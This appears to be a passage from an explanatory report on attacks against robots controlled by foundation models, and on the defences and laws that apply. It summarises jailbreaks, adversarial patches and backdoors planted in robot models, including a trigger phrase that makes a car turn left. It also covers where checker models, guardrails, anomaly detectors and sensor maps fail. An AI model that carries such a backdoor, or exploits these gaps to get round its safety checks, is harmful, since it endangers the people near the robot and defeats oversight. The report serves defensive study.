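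An attacker can also search for text that produces a chosen movement. Jones, Robey and colleagues did this in 2025 by adapting attacks on chatbots to VLA models, according to Xiaofei Wang and colleagues. Robey had earlier led the team that jailbroke the Go2.

Such an attacker has to control the instruction. Chen and colleagues consider this less realistic than altering an object, and in the stockroom they are probably right, because a person who can already instruct the robot could ask for something harmful directly. Text attacks matter more where other software screens the instructions or where an intruder can change them before they reach the model. Their effect also depends on how much the model relies on language, which *Phantom Menace* found to vary widely.

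### Tampering before the robot arrives

Unlike a visitor, a supplier can change the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or an object in view. Tests without the trigger are unlikely to reveal it. Robot builders run this risk when they customise a large model with an adapter, a small add-on file that often comes from a public website.

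BadVLA (2025) plants backdoors in VLA models during training. According to Tae and Lee, most attacks of this type do not depend on how the model produces its movements, but FlowHijack (2026) does. It exploits the growth of early errors in flow matching so that the trigger leads the robot to behaviour the attacker has chosen. This requires access to the training process, which is far more access than a sticker requires, but it gives the attacker more control than Tae and Lee's patch, which can only make the robot fail.

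*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) studies backdoors in language models that command a ROS 2 robot. The model turns a user's typed instruction into a structured command containing a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration, which a ROS 2 node publishes as a velocity message. The experiments used a simulator and a small real robot car, with four openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, and the hidden behaviour was a left turn, whatever the user had asked for.

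The effect of the backdoor depended on where it was planted. In one version, the trigger changed the model's plain-English description of the movement. This usually did no harm, because the model went back to the user's request when it wrote the structured command. In the other version, the backdoor was in the structured commands themselves, and the car turned left in about 83 per cent of attempts. An attacker therefore has to know the robot's command format, but for popular open-source robot software that format is public.

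Without the trigger, the tampered models still carried out more than 93 per cent of instructions correctly, compared with almost all for the originals, and both responded in under a second. An owner might notice the difference in a careful before-and-after comparison, but probably not by trying a dozen commands. The middleware would not raise an alarm either, for the same reason as with the notice on shelf three.

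### A second model as a checker

Xie and Wei-Kocsis then added another language model to compare each command with the user's original request and block any that did not match. The attack success rate fell from 83 to about 20 per cent, and the checker rarely blocked legitimate commands.

The checker increased the time from instruction to movement from under 1 second to between 8 and 9 seconds. In the researchers' examples, each command moves the car for one second, so a car that waited for the checker every time would stand still for most of its journey. If "stop" had to go through the same check, the car would keep moving for those 8 to 9 seconds unless its current command ended first.

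The delay could be acceptable for a stockroom robot if the checker examined one plan per order and a separate stop button bypassed the checker. The checker also needs a trustworthy model, so a hospital that downloaded the robot's model and the checker's model from the same unknown supplier would gain little. The checker compares the command only with the request, so it would miss a harmful command that matches a harmful request.

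This kind of check suits an LLM planner, whose commands are readable. A VLA model produces several small movements a second, and it is much harder to check whether "shift the hand four millimetres left" fits the instruction "put the gloves in the tray".

### Retraining the model

The main defence within a VLA model is adversarial training on disturbed examples, as in *Phantom Menace*. Rather than only adding random noise, Guo and colleagues' method searches for the movement errors that the model handles worst and keeps choosing the type of disturbed input that currently harms the model's performance most. The table shows how often π0 completed its simulated tasks before and after this training, for some of the 17 disturbances.

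| Disturbance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels in the image | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Changed words in the instruction | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Constant error in the movements | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Outside force on the arm | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% |

Ordinary performance fell by only half a percentage point. The gains were large for camera faults and small for physical ones. Choosing the training disturbances at random left the average at 61.8 per cent, slightly worse than no special training, apparently because the model learned to handle little beyond the easy disturbances.

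The retrained model also did well on a real FR5 arm, especially when it had few demonstrations to learn from. With 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl, it completed 92.5 per cent of the disturbed attempts, compared with 37.5 per cent for the ordinary π0. With 100 demonstrations, π0 still completed only 65 per cent.

Success under ordinary conditions fell more in *Phantom Menace*. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu and colleagues warn that adversarial training of a large VLA model takes enormous amounts of data and computing and can substantially reduce its performance. They give this as a reason for not using it in their own work, but they don't measure the loss.

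Retraining may have had little downside in Guo and colleagues' study partly because the changes they trained against, such as dead pixels and rotated images, leave the task recognisable. The right movement stays the same, so the model can learn to ignore the change. Guo and colleagues did not test the retrained model on a patch like Tae and Lee's, so their results do not show whether it would resist one.

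Some of Wang and colleagues' patches came to look like the joints of a robot arm, which suggests that OpenVLA had learned to rely on the appearance of the one arm in its training pictures. They propose training on pictures of several robots working together, but none of these studies has tried this.

### Cleaning the picture

A less demanding defence is to process the camera picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller, worked surprisingly well against Tae and Lee's patch. With strong compression, the attack's success rate fell to 0–12 per cent on three of the four groups of tasks and to 16–21 per cent on the fourth, which contains the long tasks.

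Compression can also remove detail that the robot needs. Across the settings tested, the ordinary success rate fell as low as 71 per cent in at least one group, whereas π0 without compression never fell below 87 per cent. An attacker who knows about the filter can also prepare for it. When Tae and Lee computed a new patch that accounted for the compression, the attack's success rate rose from 2 to 28.7 per cent. That is still far below 99.8 per cent, so the filter is worth using if the robot can still do its job.

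The same filter barely helped in other studies. Chen and colleagues tried compression, blurring, added noise and a reduced number of colours against their object patterns, but OpenVLA's failure rate stayed at about 87 per cent. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues got a similar result with compression and blurring.

BYOVLA, a more elaborate method, uses other large models to find the parts of the picture that disturb the robot and paint over them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it raised π0's success under camera disturbances by 4 percentage points on average but did not improve it under other kinds. It also took about 50 times as long, so a task that needed 11 seconds of computing with π0 alone would need more than nine minutes.

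## Which defences limit physical harm, and what do the rules require?

Adversarial training and image filters are meant to keep a model from choosing the wrong movement. Neither works every time, so an owner also needs defences that limit the damage when the model is wrong. Defences closest to the motors are the most dependable, because they act on the movement itself.

### Limits at the motors

A safety controller does not process prompts, so it applies the same limits whether a command comes from a jailbroken planner, a forged velocity message or a programmer's typing error. Text filters cannot replace it because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a filter for harmful language does not check whether a movement suits the machine or the room, and an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement.

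For robots that work beside people, a specification called ISO/TS 15066 defines several ways of sharing the space. One limits force, so the robot may touch a person but not hard enough to injure them. Another keeps a distance, which engineers calculate roughly like this:

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop. $B$ is its braking distance and $C$ is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the stockroom robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it has to begin stopping when a person is 1.3 metres away. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.8 metres.

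A speed limit also reduces the harm if the robot hits someone, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A 50-kilogram robot dog carries 225 joules at 3 metres per second but only 25 at 1 metre per second.

An emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button. It also has to suit the machine. Cutting the power holds most robot arms still, because their brakes engage, but it can make a legged robot collapse on anyone next to it.

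All of these limits leave gaps. An arm can slowly pour boiling water over a patient without exceeding a speed or force limit. Distance monitoring also depends on measuring people's positions correctly. Sato and colleagues attacked lidars made for vehicles, so their results do not show how a certified safety scanner would respond to a laser attack.

The other gap is the safety controller's settings. Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for this work, a function at the second of four levels should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of continuous use. That figure covers faults but not tampering. If an intruder raises the speed limit, the controller still works correctly but enforces the wrong limit. An owner who relies on a safety controller for security should keep its password separate from the robot's other passwords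 and compare its settings with the installation record after every service visit.

### Fewer ways in

Network separation means putting the robot on its own part of the network and allowing only the connections it needs. In the hospital, the stockroom tablet could send orders to the robot and the robot could reach the model's server, but the guest Wi-Fi could reach neither the robot nor the server. IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, calls these separate areas zones and the permitted links between them conduits.

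Router rules have to cover traffic both to and from the robot. The router in front of the Brown researchers' Baxter robot blocked outgoing sensor readings but let incoming joint commands through.

Least privilege applies the same idea inside the robot. Each program and account gets only the access its job requires. The LLM planner may send goals to Nav2 but cannot publish velocities or switch off obstacle avoidance. The program that receives the model's output does not run as root. These measures take little effort and also help against undiscovered flaws, but they do not protect against the notice on shelf three.

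### Watching ROS 2 traffic

An intruder who gets past these barriers may still cause unusual traffic. Anomaly detection software learns a robot's normal activity and raises an alarm when that activity changes. Fixed rules can catch known attacks but may miss new ones, and few robot owners have recordings of attacks to train detection software on.

Boone and Afghah (2025), in *Securing Swarms*, tried to transfer that knowledge from another system. They used 53 hours of labelled network traffic, including attacks, from an industrial water tank, and four days of data from a ROS 2 system called ROSPaCe. The robot data covered the network, the operating system and ROS 2 itself, and included scans, floods of messages and an attack that crashes a node. Their software compresses both kinds of data into short numerical summaries, and is trained until another network cannot tell which system a summary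 came from. It then classifies each summary as normal or attack.

| Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank (labelled in training) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.95% |
| ROS 2 system (unlabelled in training) | 87.9% | 88.8% | 95.4% |

Accuracy is the share of samples the software sorted correctly. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right, and recall is the share of attacks it caught.

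The problem is worse than a drop of 11 points suggests. The three figures for the ROS 2 system are consistent only if the software got roughly a third of the smaller class wrong. If "attack" was the larger class, the software raised false alarms on about a third of normal traffic, and if "normal" was the larger class, it missed about a third of the attacks. Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 860 false alarms a day if the software checked the robot every second.

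The software's training also included unlabelled data from the ROS 2 system, so that system was not entirely new to it. The method has not been tested on a robot whose data was entirely absent from training.

Boone and Afghah's results are mixed, although they write that their method outperforms others. Three simpler detectors balanced precision and recall better than the new method when trained only on normal robot data. One of these results seems meaningless, because the detector's scores are exactly what it would get by putting every sample in the same class. The three detectors' accuracy fell to between 14 and 21 per cent when they were trained on a mixture of normal and abnormal data. The new method's advantage is that it doesn't need a recording guaranteed to be free of attacks.

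Traffic monitoring suits attacks that change the traffic. It would probably not notice the diverted delivery to the loading bay.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A run-time guardrail checks what the model proposes and blocks or changes it before the robot acts. Of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues collected, 36 directly study a foundation model in a robot's control loop, and run-time guardrails are among the most common defences.

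In 2025, the Pennsylvania researchers who had jailbroken the Go2 introduced RoboGuard. The owner writes general safety rules, such as not blocking exits. A separate language model, which never receives the user's words, applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and turns them into formal constraints. A planning program then changes the proposed plan only as much as needed to satisfy them. Under strong jailbreaks, in simulation and on real robots, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, and safe plans still worked.

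Keeping the user's words away from the checking model protects well against jailbreaks. It protects less well against attacks that falsify the robot's surroundings, because the map comes from the robot's own sensors. If an attacker uses a laser to remove a person from the map, the map no longer shows a reason to block a plan that endangers that person. A 2.5 per cent success rate still means one attempt in 40 works, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

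AgentSpec, another 2025 system, uses explicit rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In its developers' tests, the rules stopped every hazardous action by embodied agents and added only milliseconds of delay. But someone has to anticipate the hazards before writing the rules. When the developers had a language model write the rules instead, the rules caught about 71 per cent of the risks, and about 4 per cent of their alarms were false.

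The time available to a checker depends on how often the robot issues commands. A checker has 1 to 10 milliseconds on a robot dog that corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and 200 milliseconds with a VLA model that produces five movements a second. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's second language model takes 8 to 9 seconds, which is far too slow for either.

Fast checks therefore use arithmetic. Feng and colleagues describe control barrier functions as one way to keep a robot within safe states. The engineer defines a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from a person minus a minimum distance. The check permits a command $u$ only if:

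$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's current state, $\dot h$ is how fast the safety margin changes under the command, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the rule is. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a minimum distance of half a metre, a robot 2 metres from a person may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 0.7 metres it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and at half a metre it may come no closer. The computer can work this out within a control cycle, even if the command came from a VLA model with no readable plan. But the rule covers only hazards that somebody has expressed as a number, such as a distance, and an instruction like "do not give this patient penicillin" is hard to express that way.

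The table sets these defences against the attackers they are aimed at.

| Defence | Main attacker | What tests have shown | Missed or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Anyone who causes a bad movement | Certified limits on speed, force and position | Harm within the limits; altered settings |
| Network separation | Person on another network | Can block access, if the rules cover both directions | Passers-by; Bluetooth; the maker's cloud service |
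| Anomaly detection | Person on the robot's network | Catches many recorded scans, floods and crashes | A robot absent from training; signs and speech |
| Plan guardrail (RoboGuard) | User who jailbreaks the planner | Unsafe plans cut from 92% to below 2.5% | False sensor data; movements from a VLA model |
| Second language model | Supplier who plants a backdoor | Backdoor success cut from 83% to about 20% | A checker from the same supplier |

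Most rows don't list a hostile cloud service in the last column because few researchers have tested one. A guardrail on the robot could check plans from the cloud like any others, but one running in the same cloud could not be trusted to do so.

### Two standards

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the company that makes an industrial robot and one for the company that builds it into a working cell. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066. The standard covers only industrial robots, so it does not apply to a robot vacuum or a robot dog in a park.

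IEC 62443 divides security work among the owner, the installer and the maker of each component. It grades protection from level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with large resources. Its requirements include checking identities, limiting what each user can do, restricting data flows and responding to incidents. A robot run by a foundation model could meet all of these requirements and still follow malicious instructions on a notice taped to a shelf.

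Both standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A hospital can require them in a purchase contract, which may be the quickest way to make them binding.

### What European law requires

Two European laws will turn some of this into legal duties, on different dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
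| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for AI safety requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since September, companies have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the time limit as 24 hours. The European Commission says companies report through a single platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency set up.

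The duty to report also covers old robots. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it applies no matter when the maker sold the product, even after support has ended. But the maker has to act only on what it knows, and does not have to search its old products for flaws. The duty begins when attackers exploit a flaw. INCIBE knew of no attacks using the Vision 60 flaws, so those flaws alone would not have triggered it.

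From December 2027 the Act will require makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. A company that ships a ROS 2 robot with SROS2 off would probably have to show how else it prevents unauthorised access. Products on the market before that date, including many of today's robots, are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

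The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), deals with injury more directly. A machine must be designed so that connecting another device to it "does not lead to a hazardous situation". It must also record changes to its safety software, which would help an investigator who suspects tampering.

CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint paper from several machinery associations, argues that the new requirements overlap with other new laws, so manufacturers may interpret them differently. The associations wanted the cybersecurity provisions to take effect almost 11 months later, at the same time as the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they put the cost at more than €1 million per type of machine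 platform and complained that the technical standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the danger of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had not prepared by now would not do so with extra time.

The unions are persuasive about remote access, which the Milan researchers demonstrated on a real arm in 2017. The associations also have a fair point about missing standards, because without them a small manufacturer has to guess what an inspector will accept. The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 without granting the delay, and in August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

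Under the same amendment, most technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, so that a manufacturer does not have to pass two assessments. The European Commission has to write these requirements so that they apply by August 2028.

They will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a product under the regulation. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include a vision system that detects people. An LLM planner that only chooses where the stockroom robot goes next might not count, even though it is the part the notice misleads. How much of the risk from foundation models the law covers will depend on the Commission's wording.

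### The American restriction

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves equipment that emits radio signals, which includes nearly every modern robot. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security risk. A group of government agencies made the decision, and the FCC had to carry it out.

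New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep selling models the FCC has already approved, owners may keep using their robots, and the federal government may still buy them.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the definition covers robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms) including any docking station, can work at a distance from an operator, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Humanoids and robot dogs qualify, as do some robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices and drones, though a separate entry covers foreign drones.

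Whether a robot counts as "foreign" depends on where it is made, not on the company's nationality. To count as American, it must be made in the United States, and in principle American parts must make up more than 65 per cent of its cost. The Department of War can exempt a device, but applicants must present a plan for moving production to the United States.

The FCC has already made exceptions to its restrictions on new foreign robots. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the agency gave Intel a one-year waiver in October to avoid disrupting the company's chip manufacturing. Paganini's *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (2026) notes that approved devices may receive security updates until 2029.

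### Does it matter where a robot was made?

The best argument for the restriction is that if a maker can update a robot's software from its own servers, it can change what the robot does after any inspection, and a hostile government could force it to. The agencies warned that foreign actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". They also cited real flaws, including UniPwn in Unitree's robots (Antipov, 2026, *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности*). A country that depends on foreign robots also risks losing parts and repairs in a crisis.

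Published flaws are a weaker argument for the restriction, because robots from other countries have them too. The Vision 60, with its missing login, comes from an American company. The PolyScope flaw was in Danish robot arms, which the restriction leaves out because they don't move around. UniPwn shows that Unitree's engineers made serious mistakes, but not that they meant to spy on anyone, and an attacker from any country could have exploited those mistakes.

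The rule is also an imperfect guide to which robots pose the risk it targets. Morrison Foerster notes that the 65 per cent test does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, so a robot assembled in America might still contain a foreign computer. A newer FCC rule bars certain components from named companies such as Huawei, but *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that it does not cover parts from foreign makers it doesn't name. Shops can also keep selling older foreign models, while a redesigned version with better protection needs a new approval that it probably can't get.

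Origin rules make sense against a supplier who turns hostile, though independently checking each update and using robots that work without the maker's cloud would reduce the same risk for machines from any country. The European approach is better suited to stopping a stranger from taking over a badly designed robot, because it regulates how the robot is built. Origin rules don't ensure that domestic robots are secure, so an American hospital that buys only those still has to check whether each one requires a login.
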